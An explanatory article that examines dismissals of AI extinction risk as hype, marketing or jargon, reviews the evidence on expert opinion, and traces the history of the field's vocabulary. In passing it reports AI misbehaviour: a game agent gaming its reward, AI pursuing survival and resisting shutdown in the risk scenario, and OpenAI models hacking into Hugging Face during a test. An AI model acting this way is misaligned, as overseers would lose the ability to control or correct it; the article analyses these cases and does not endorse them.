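# Dismissals of AI extinction risk as hype or jargon, and the evidence on expert opinion

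## What the dispute is about

Some AI researchers, company executives and public figures warn that artificial intelligence could one day kill everyone. Some critics argue that machines will never be able to do this, or not for a long time. Many others dismiss the warning as marketing, science fiction or insiders' jargon, and say that scientists in general do not take it seriously.

Two articles from September 2026 illustrate the dispute. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that his colleagues in the industry sincerely thought AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". It also quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. A week later, Richard Seymour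 answered in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*. He wrote that insiders who talk this way mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment, and that their "extinction fantasy" draws attention away from damage AI is already doing.

Whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on whether Seymour is right about the insiders' motives, so his argument is a dismissal rather than a rebuttal. The optimists in the same *Los Angeles Times* article offer a rebuttal, because anyone can examine their claim without knowing who pays them. They say that even the strongest AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attempts easy to stop.

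### The scenario

The warning describes a scenario in which companies build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and the system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. People notice too late, or they notice in time but cannot stop it.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives the usual explanation of why an AI might have the wrong aims, although its conclusion is sceptical. Developers have to specify a system's goals, and the system then pursues what they specified, which may differ from what they meant. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for scoring points in a racing game, and it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of racing. This is harmless in a game, but a much more capable system might work out that staying switched on and controlling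 its surroundings would help with almost any goal. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, regards survival as the most dangerous of these subgoals. Making AI pursue the goals its designers or users intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it for systems smarter than people.

The most commonly cited ways AI could kill people are hacking, engineered viruses and attacks on water, power or weapons systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of the danger, predicts in *The Problem* (2024) that if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe".

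The argument that AI could cause human extinction does not require a machine that is conscious or hates anybody. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point at length. It also explains that the argument depends on certain conditions, so it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist being switched off. The paper includes other routes to extinction, such as deliberate misuse by people and careless deployment under competitive pressure. Jacobin illustrated Seymour's article with a still from *Terminator 2*. A vengeful robot is easier to ridicule than a badly specified goal, so it helps to check which one a critic has in mind.

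### Four outcomes that people confuse

Extinction means that no human beings are left alive. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and people live far apart in very different circumstances, so an argument that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why no group anywhere would survive.

Existential risk is a wider category than extinction risk. It also includes any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors could never recover. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human control over the future. People might remain numerous, healthy and even rich, but have no further say in where civilisation goes. This could happen without a disaster, through a long series of individually reasonable decisions to let machines decide. It counts as existential only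 if people lose the means to take back control.

"Catastrophe" has no fixed meaning, which complicates the dispute. For its panel of experts, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defined it as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage, would meet that definition. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, asked instead about an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* article on whether AI will kill everyone. That death toll is some 800 times higher than the first threshold, but still far short of extinction.

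A Gizmodo article on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a well-known survey, reported the chance of extinction or disempowerment as the chance of extinction alone. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the survey four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the survey asks researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2023 was 5%. Gizmodo's headline was *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, and the article's first sentence was about AI that will "wipe out humanity". A researcher who thought extinction next to impossible and a permanent loss of control 5% likely would have given the same answer as one who put the whole 5% on extinction. A respondent's 5% is therefore only an upper limit on that respondent's estimate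 for extinction.

The informal term p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is open to the same mistake, because people often quote it without a definition or a date. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of AI going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at 10–25%, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the same 10–25% to show the range of estimates of "extinction risk", although it also warns that definitions of doom vary. Dates can change too. Hubinger said "within the next decade", but a summary at the top of the *Los Angeles Times* article gives "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

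### Four claims inside the dismissal

Critics tend to combine several charges, as Seymour does with two of them. Each charge needs different evidence, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

One charge is that interested parties, chiefly AI companies and the commentators around them, coined the words in which people discuss the risk. Dated publications and records of who employed their authors at the time can test this. A milder version grants that the ideas are old but says the industry took them over. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes this milder charge. It accuses the industry of setting the terms of the debate, but also traces the fear of rebellious machines to nineteenth-century fiction, long before AI companies existed to profit from it. Neither version, if true, would show that the risk is small, because interested parties can coin a word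 for something real.

The charge about motive is that the warnings serve the people who give them, through either salesmanship or regulatory capture. The salesmanship argument, made by Serazio (2026) in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, is that a product that could end the world must be powerful. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to benefit the firms they are supposed to restrain, for example by making life harder for new competitors. If these explanations are right, salesmanship should bring in customers and investors, and companies seeking capture should lobby for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues against the marketing theory on the grounds that the warnings invite hearings and pauses just when the companies need growth. It adds that the whistleblowers themselves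 can benefit from speaking up, through podcasts and book deals.

Whether the warnings are sincere has to be tested separately. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon denied that he was taking part in a marketing stunt and said that executives tone down their fears for the press. Private messages and sworn testimony could confirm or refute this. But proof of sincerity would not settle the charge about motive, because a sincere warning can also raise a company's share price.

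Another charge is that attention to extinction distracts from the harms AI does now. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that if governments write their rules for an imagined future, "we lose sight of where the real power lies". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who say discrimination, privacy and labour rights are being neglected. Researchers can test for this effect on individuals by showing some people extinction stories and others something else, then measuring how much each group cares about present harms. Finding out whether legislators and funders shift their time and money would require budgets and legislative records. Calling the attention a distraction also assumes that the risk is not large, since a large risk would deserve attention.

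The last charge is that experts do not share the fear, or that the people who voice it are not the relevant experts. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and holds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Surveys, forecasts and joint statements are the obvious evidence, but they cannot settle the dispute until it is clear who the experts are and what they are supposed to agree on.

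### What "experts agree" could mean

The weakest version of the claim is that the risk is not negligible. Expert belief in even this much is enough to refute anyone who says that nobody serious is worried. Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, puts most weight on this version. In remarks reported by OODA Loop, she calls the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" much more telling than the exact percentage.

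A stronger meaning is that experts agree on the size of the risk, and the ESPAI is evidence against that. In its December 2024 round, the answers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 1%, 10% and 25%, so even the middle half of the answers differ by up to a factor of 25. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from these figures that the field cannot agree on anything. He is right about the size of the risk, but his conclusion is too strong, because about three in four researchers gave a chance of at least 1%, which is wide agreement that the risk is not negligible. Estimates from individual insiders are even harder to compare. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists Hubinger's figure with two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams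 of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Or experts might agree that the risk should be a priority, which is a judgement about what to do and doesn't require a probability. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* calls for making the risk "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" and gives no probability. People with very different estimates can hold that view; one of Hanania's readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy. People can also accept that the risk is real but deny that it should be a priority. Brookings did so in July 2025, arguing that general intelligence looked remote and present harms were more urgent. The argument about remoteness now looks weak, because it relied on AI agents being nowhere near able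 to do research, and a little over a year later AI was answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

People who warn of the risk blur these meanings as readily as their critics do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that should be addressed. It cites the 2023 statement, which is about the risk's priority; Bengio's personal estimate of 20%, which is about its size; and a survey in which 38% of the researchers who responded, a large minority, gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

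### Who counts as an expert

Machine-learning researchers are usually chosen as the experts because they know how the systems work. The ESPAI surveys researchers who publish at leading academic venues. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, reports that the survey's organizers think it probably under-represents staff at the most advanced companies, which publish less and less at those venues. The survey may therefore include too few of the people who work most closely with the strongest models.

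Safety researchers have thought hardest about the scenario, but many also chose the work because it already worried them, so a high average among them partly reflects who joins the field. This kind of self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event on the subject nearly the same question as ESPAI. Their median answer before the event began was around 50%, ten times the median among the researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2023. Small changes in wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, and the paper lists the self-selected audience among the likely reasons.

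Forecasters bring a different qualification, a measured record of accuracy. Superforecasters have the best records, but they earned them on short-range questions, and nobody has a record on human extinction. Social scientists and governance specialists know how institutions behave under strain, and the scenario depends on that as much as on software. The MIT panel included several of these groups. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* lists AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists from 37 countries.

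Agreement within a group is weak evidence of knowledge. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the ESPAI question. The middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the human researchers' estimates ranged from 0% to 100%. Models that learned from much the same text are likely to agree.

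Judging whether AI could cause extinction takes expertise in several fields. Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to extinction into steps: an AI does something hazardous, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation breaks down, and no survivors recover. Machine-learning researchers know about the beginning of this sequence, epidemiologists about the spread of an engineered disease, and disaster researchers about recovery. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, makes a similar distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He writes that Coxon is qualified to say what his colleagues believe, but that some of his other claims lie outside his expertise. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports Marcus's complaint that most insiders who predict extinction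 know very little about the fields their scenarios involve. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to sceptics such as Emily Bender, a linguist whose expertise, like Coxon's, covers only some of the steps. Bender herself asks for many different kinds of expertise, and objects in Prospect to how news coverage decides who is an expert.

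## Who dismisses extinction warnings, and what they say

Critics on the left and right dismiss the extinction warnings, as do some computer scientists. Seymour argues in the socialist magazine Jacobin that the warnings are a sales pitch. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, published in the right-wing newsletter The Dossier, treats them as a pretext for government control. Several computer scientists with long careers in AI also reject them, usually because they find extinction implausible. Some of these critics cite documents or make arguments that a reader can check, while others infer that a warning was made because it might benefit a company.

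### Objections to the vocabulary

Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist who once worked on Google's Ethical AI team, begin *The AI Con* (2025) with a US Senate forum in late 2023. Senator Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone present, including Bengio and a co-founder of Anthropic, for their p(doom) and their "p(hope)". The estimates reportedly ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think the notation makes a fantasy look like a measurement. They call it a "ruse" that keeps people in awe of AI companies and distracts them from what those companies are doing.

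Bender and Hanna also object to "AI", which they call a marketing term. It covers software for setting bail, sorting photos, recommending films, transcribing speech and generating text. They argue that once people think of all these as one kind of intelligence, someone impressed by a chatbot will more readily accept an algorithm that decides who gets social benefits. They would rather talk about automation and ask exactly what a given program automates. Their own account of the term's history complicates the marketing label, though. The mathematician John McCarthy chose the phrase for an academic workshop in 1956, partly to keep out a rival, and companies that sold speech recognition or machine translation didn't use it before the 2010s. Still, Bender and Hanna would add that the early researchers were already making inflated claims to win military funding.

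The science writer Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, objects to the term "artificial general intelligence", which usually means the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as an average person. He points out that its proponents, when asked, leave out empathy and emotional intelligence. He considers the remaining "grab-bag" of abilities something that engineers can perhaps build and companies can sell, but meaningless as a scientific description of human intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but the extinction scenario depends on a machine that plans and hacks better than people do, which it could do without empathy. Other critics trace the vocabulary to a group of futurist movements that they label TESCREAL.

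### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Jacobin). For example, if a company boasts that its advertising software can control what people buy, a critic who warns that the software is destroying free will has accepted the boast and publicized it, even though she meant to attack the company. Seymour applies the word to insiders who warn about their own products. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, redefines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that promotes the power of technology. The newer meaning adds an accusation of intent, since a company that exaggerates its own dangers to win customers does so on purpose, while a critic can spread hype by mistake.

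Seymour's more interesting argument is about the machines themselves. He writes that a language model is a fixed mathematical function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may still speak of its goals, because treating it as if it wanted things helps them predict its behaviour. In his view, the extinction scenario mistakes this way of speaking for a real cause that can produce subgoals such as survival. This rebuttal would matter a great deal if it worked, but a thermostat heats the house without having desires. If describing a system as trying to stay on correctly predicts that it will interfere with attempts to switch it off, people have the same problem whether or not the goal is real.

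Seymour thinks belief in the danger drives the business, and he doesn't accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying about it. People who fear AI, he argues, tell themselves that careful developers must build it before reckless ones do. The founding of OpenAI in 2015 supports his point, because such fears were part of the case for creating a competitor to DeepMind. Marcus similarly writes that whenever the doomers scream, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". His claim is harder to establish, because the products improved a great deal over the same decade, which also gave investors reason to put in money.

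Most other versions of the charge infer the motive from behaviour that looks odd. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls it "doom trolling" and imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. That would sound absurd from Ford, but regulators would then order a recall, and many of the people who warn about AI want something similar for it. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* points out that nearly all the insiders who predict disaster keep working on AI, and concludes that they want the public to stop asking whether to build it and ask only how. In a passage quoted by Walters (2025) in *The ouroboros of hype*, Bender and Hanna argue that people who feared for humanity's future would be working to cut carbon emissions, yet the industry is racing to build larger models that use more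 energy. All this conduct fits a sales pitch, but it also fits Seymour's sincere believer, who stays in the job because somebody worse would take over.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the scientific findings directly. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies are doing something new, which not even the nuclear industry tried, by drawing attention to disasters that have not happened. He says this makes present problems look small and the companies look indispensable.

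His evidence is a change in how officials talk. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 list risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of that year's extinction statement, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

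This shows that politicians changed their vocabulary in 2023, but not that companies planned the change. Kayser-Bril partly concedes this, since he thinks executives more likely noticed the story's power and used it than agreed on it in secret. He also simplifies who was giving the warnings. He presents the March 2023 call for a moratorium as something that executives demanded and then ignored, but more than a thousand people signed it, including Marcus, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a nonprofit compiled it and over 350 people signed it, including many researchers, as Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported at the time.

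### Fear as a way to get regulation

Prominent figures in the industry and on the political right have made the charge of regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. That month, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, used X to accuse the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jay Clayton has since become the administration's AI czar, according to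 thezvi's *AI #189*.

These critics had financial interests too. Ng invests in AI startups, and LeCun defended open release while his employer, Meta, was giving away its models. If a financial interest discredits a warning, it also discredits these reassurances.

TechCentral.ie makes the same charge, though its writer admits to not knowing why executives are asking governments to slow them down. The writer suggests that AI companies are running out of time to make a profit, that their customers can switch to a rival at almost no cost, and that the right regulations would keep new rivals out. The Dossier compares AI warnings with climate politics, in which, it says, prophets name a date for catastrophe, demand sweeping state power and then name a later date. It points out that the environmentalist Bill McKibben signed the 2023 extinction statement and that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*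 warns about both dangers. This overlap is not evidence about either danger, and global warming is a poor example of a false alarm.

Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies talk about extinction to escape regulation, while Sacks thinks they do it to obtain regulation. A company could oppose one law and welcome another, so both might be right about different cases. But if critics count any position on any law as proof of self-interest, no evidence could disprove their theory. To make it testable, they need to say in advance which laws a self-interested company would support.

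### Present harms and misplaced blame

Bender and Hanna contrast p(doom) with harms that have already happened. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because face-recognition software had matched his driving licence to footage of a thief. In 2023 they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after another false match. Teenagers use apps that produce fake nude pictures to bully their classmates. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises Seymour's list of harms, which includes the water and energy that data centres consume and the use of automation as a threat to hold down wages before machines can replace anyone. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that inflated claims have encouraged people to use AI in war and health care before it is ready.

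AI's present harms are real, but listing them doesn't show that extinction talk makes anyone neglect them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that it might, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year and academics can study only so many problems. Rules designed for one danger can also obstruct work on another. For example, restricting the open release of models might help prevent an uncontrollable system, but it could make it harder to inspect AI or prevent monopolies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had already answered the general complaint about distraction in Popular Science, where he said that dealing only with present harms would be reckless, and that ignoring them would be just as reckless.

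In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test, and many reports said the models had "gone rogue". According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the models a route to the internet. She said its staff could have switched the models off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball also thinks that talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI avoid blame, and he is right however large the extinction risk may be. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender calls for laws that govern companies, on matters such as privacy, fraud and the environmental effects of data centres, and opposes laws that treat the technology as a thinking machine. A law requiring companies to keep control of their systems would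 seem to meet her criteria.

### Who gets treated as an expert

In Prospect, Bender laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Her complaint, as Ball explains it, is that journalists treat a job at an AI company as the qualification for predicting what AI will do to the world. They believe people in the industry whether they promise paradise or disaster, and they either ignore outside critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

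Ball gives two examples of interviewers who didn't challenge the warnings. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." When CNN asked Coxon how extinction would happen, he told viewers to think about the Hugging Face break-in. Ball writes that he could have made up that story himself, and that the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything better. Jones also complains that reporters repeat round numbers and seldom ask for evidence.

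They are right about the interviews, but there might still be a good answer to the question that nobody asked. The complaint also doesn't fit Hinton well, because he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Ball replies that Hinton thinks today's AI may be conscious, a view that very few cognitive scientists share. That is a good reason to distrust Hinton on consciousness, but a weaker reason to distrust him on what AI systems may be able to do.

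### Sceptics who dispute the scenario

Marcus thinks extinction by 2030 is not worth worrying about. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over the world or will do so soon, and they are not yet superintelligent, although he presumes they will be eventually. His main objection, which would apply even if both of these changed, is that he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction give a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He praises it as a call to take AI risk seriously but finds its account of extinction weak. He also thinks people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work and underestimate humanity.

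Marcus disputes the timing and the scenario but accepts that AI is dangerous, so citing him as evidence that AI is safe misreads him. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his prediction that AI will cost human lives and his view that the White House's reliance on self-policing leaves infrastructure vulnerable. In another post, which Talking Points Memo quotes, he says that Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but calls Coxon's account of the thinking inside the labs "disconcerting (and plausible)". Similarly, in 2023 he signed the call for a pause but not the extinction statement.

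Richards and colleagues make a more detailed case. Three of them are academics in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google. They begin by saying that one species drives another to extinction by competing for its resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. They argue that intelligence is not the deciding factor, since the spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Devonian period, and many of the animals that died were surely cleverer than plants.

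They argue that AI can do none of the three on its own. People supply its electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would want to keep people alive. It could do without them only after somebody had automated mining, shipping, chipmaking, power stations and construction, and each step would be a "checkpoint" where people could intervene. AI can't hunt anyone without control of terrible weapons, which governments can refuse to give it. Its effect on the climate depends on data centres, and people decide whether to build those. The article also considers whether AI might manipulate people into doing such things for it, and recommends teaching people to resist manipulation and developing software against it, as companies already do with fraudulent emails.

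Dependence on people is a real obstacle, but the authors say it holds only "for now". The checkpoints help only if someone is watching and willing to stop, and at OpenAI in July 2026 nobody was. Companies might also automate each step because doing so is profitable, without anyone deciding to make humans unnecessary. Training against fraudulent emails seems weak protection from a system assumed to outthink people at almost everything.

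The article accepts that extinction is possible and denies only that preventing it should be a global priority. It compares the argument for prioritizing it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely the loss is. The comparison works only against people who think the probability is tiny, and Hubinger puts it above 10%.

Other technical sceptics expect people to behave sensibly. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) describes research by Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They found that AI could not cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate without human action. An actor trying to cause extinction would also face serious obstacles, but they concluded that the threat "cannot be ruled out". Moshe Vardi,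 a computer scientist at Rice University, told Shapira in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives* that people would have to be "incredible idiots" to let technology go so far. He considers extinction very unlikely, but he signed the 2023 statement.

### Where the critics contradict one another

Some critics think AI is too weak to be dangerous. Defector says that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity", and TechCentral.ie writes that language models have no memory, cannot reason and cannot decide anything. This is hard to maintain about systems that, as thezvi reports, produced solutions to 90 of the 500 top open problems in mathematics in a single release in October 2026. These critics also have to hope that AI stops improving. Other critics accept that AI systems can do serious damage but say that people remain in control of them. The Los Angeles Times commentary takes this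 view of the recent hacking incidents, blaming the human handlers for encouraging the behaviour and then looking away. That account describes careless companies, so this second group needs companies to become more careful.

Those who dismiss the warnings also disagree about whether the people giving them are lying. Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the 2023 statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science. In the same article, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it a form of bluffing but said that most of the signatories "mean well". Ball and Marcus think Coxon and his colleagues are sincere. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who suspects that for some people the warning is marketing "at least in part". Big Technology calls the numbers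 guesswork but rejects the idea that the warnings are marketing.

Bender has portrayed the people behind extinction warnings sometimes as sincere believers and sometimes as cynics. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) describes a subculture that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. Two months later, Bender agreed in El Español that the apocalyptic warnings are an economic strategy, and the summary of her podcast episode with Hanna, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), refers to "AI safety" grifters. These descriptions could fit different people. *The AI Con* offers another way to reconcile them, which is that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, and what matters is that it sells. But this explanation fits liars and believers equally well, so it can't show that anyone is lying.

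Bender and Hanna are at odds with some fellow sceptics of extinction risk. Their podcast began as a takedown of an essay by Agüera y Arcas in which, they write, every paragraph was "oozing AI hype". Less than a year later, he co-wrote the Noema article arguing that extinction is very unlikely. He is a Google vice-president who promotes AI while playing down extinction risk, so his case fits poorly with the claim that the industry talks of doom to make its products look powerful.

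The political left is split too. Eight days before it published Seymour's article, Jacobin ran *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in which Garrison Lovely argued that AI does pose existential risks and that managing them will mean taking on the industry's power. In The Nation, another left-wing magazine, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Talking Points Memo considers extinction an unhelpful way to think about AI, but it also criticises left-leaning writers who reflexively disbelieved Coxon, because that response fits too easily with what they already assumed about the industry.

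## Where the vocabulary came from

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, dismisses "x-risk" as "insider jargon" and calls p(doom) the AI industry's favourite "statistic". Claims about where words come from are easier to check than claims about motive, because most of these words can be traced to a first publication with a date, a venue and an author whose employer is known, although the ideas themselves are older.

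### Warnings before the vocabulary

In May 1951 Alan Turing told BBC listeners that a machine that could think might think better than people. Even if people could still cut its power, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, treats this passage as one of the starting points for the idea of superintelligence. Turing compared the danger with the chance that pigs or rats might one day supersede us, but he thought it was much closer and said that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He was talking about humiliation more than death, but in another talk that year he expected machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

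Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closer to the modern argument in *Science* in May 1960. He warned that if we give a purpose to a machine that acts too fast for us to interfere, we had better be quite sure that it is the purpose we really want. This is now called the alignment problem. The reassurance came from the computer industry. Four months later, Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a draughts program that learned to beat him, published a refutation in the same journal. He insisted that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

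Turing's mention of *Erewhon* supports the critics who trace the fear to fiction, but researchers also influenced fiction. Shendruk tells readers to picture HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. While making that film, Stanley Kubrick sought advice on computing and AI from I. J. Good, the mathematician who had coined "intelligence explosion".

### "Intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence"

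Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind. Good had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, and the paper's title page lists his affiliations as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. The paper grew out of talks at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles in 1962 and an engineers' meeting in 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. In the note, Good also thanks a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US military. The paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*, an edited series of long articles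 rather than a refereed journal, and some bibliographies date it to 1966.

Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he wasn't sounding an alarm. Most of the paper's 58 pages are about how brains store memory and meaning. In his best-known line, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the quotation there, as people often do, but Good had added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He later became gloomier. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably be "extinction".

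The phrase "intelligence explosion" entered refereed research slowly. The philosopher David Chalmers analysed Good's argument in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, and economists have since built models of it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the equations behind these models, in which the speed of improvement depends on how capable the AI already is. If doubling the capability more than doubles the speed, growth eventually becomes faster than any exponential. Many models then predict infinite capability at a finite date, which requires the time each generation of AI takes to build the next to shrink towards zero. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. He also notes that some of the models describe AI labour becoming cheaper and more plentiful, not more intelligent, so "labour explosion"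 would be a better name. The phrase therefore has enough meaning for people to correct its use, whether or not the forecast is right.

"Superintelligence" has no clear inventor, since anyone could have formed the word by adding "super" to "intelligence". Most writers on AI risk now use it in a sense that comes from a 1998 article in a futures-studies journal by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, from Oxford University Press, made the word famous. Meta did not name a laboratory after the word until 2025.

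### "Existential risk"

Bostrom also coined "existential risk", while he was teaching philosophy at Yale. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, applied it to any threat that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Oxford's repository lists the article as peer reviewed, but Bostrom had co-founded the journal that published it. According to Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, he and David Pearce founded the journal in 1998 as *The Journal of Transhumanism*, and the World Transhumanist Association published it until 2004. Bostrom and Pearce had also founded the association. Transhumanists want technology to carry people beyond their present biological limits.

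The reviewing was real but began on a small scale. Hanson (1998), in *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*, announced that he was the new chief editor, said the journal had published two articles, and invited anyone with relevant expertise to send him a paragraph describing it. The journal has historically accepted about a fifth of submissions. So the term "existential risk" did start in a refereed article, but that article's author had created the journal and shared its cause.

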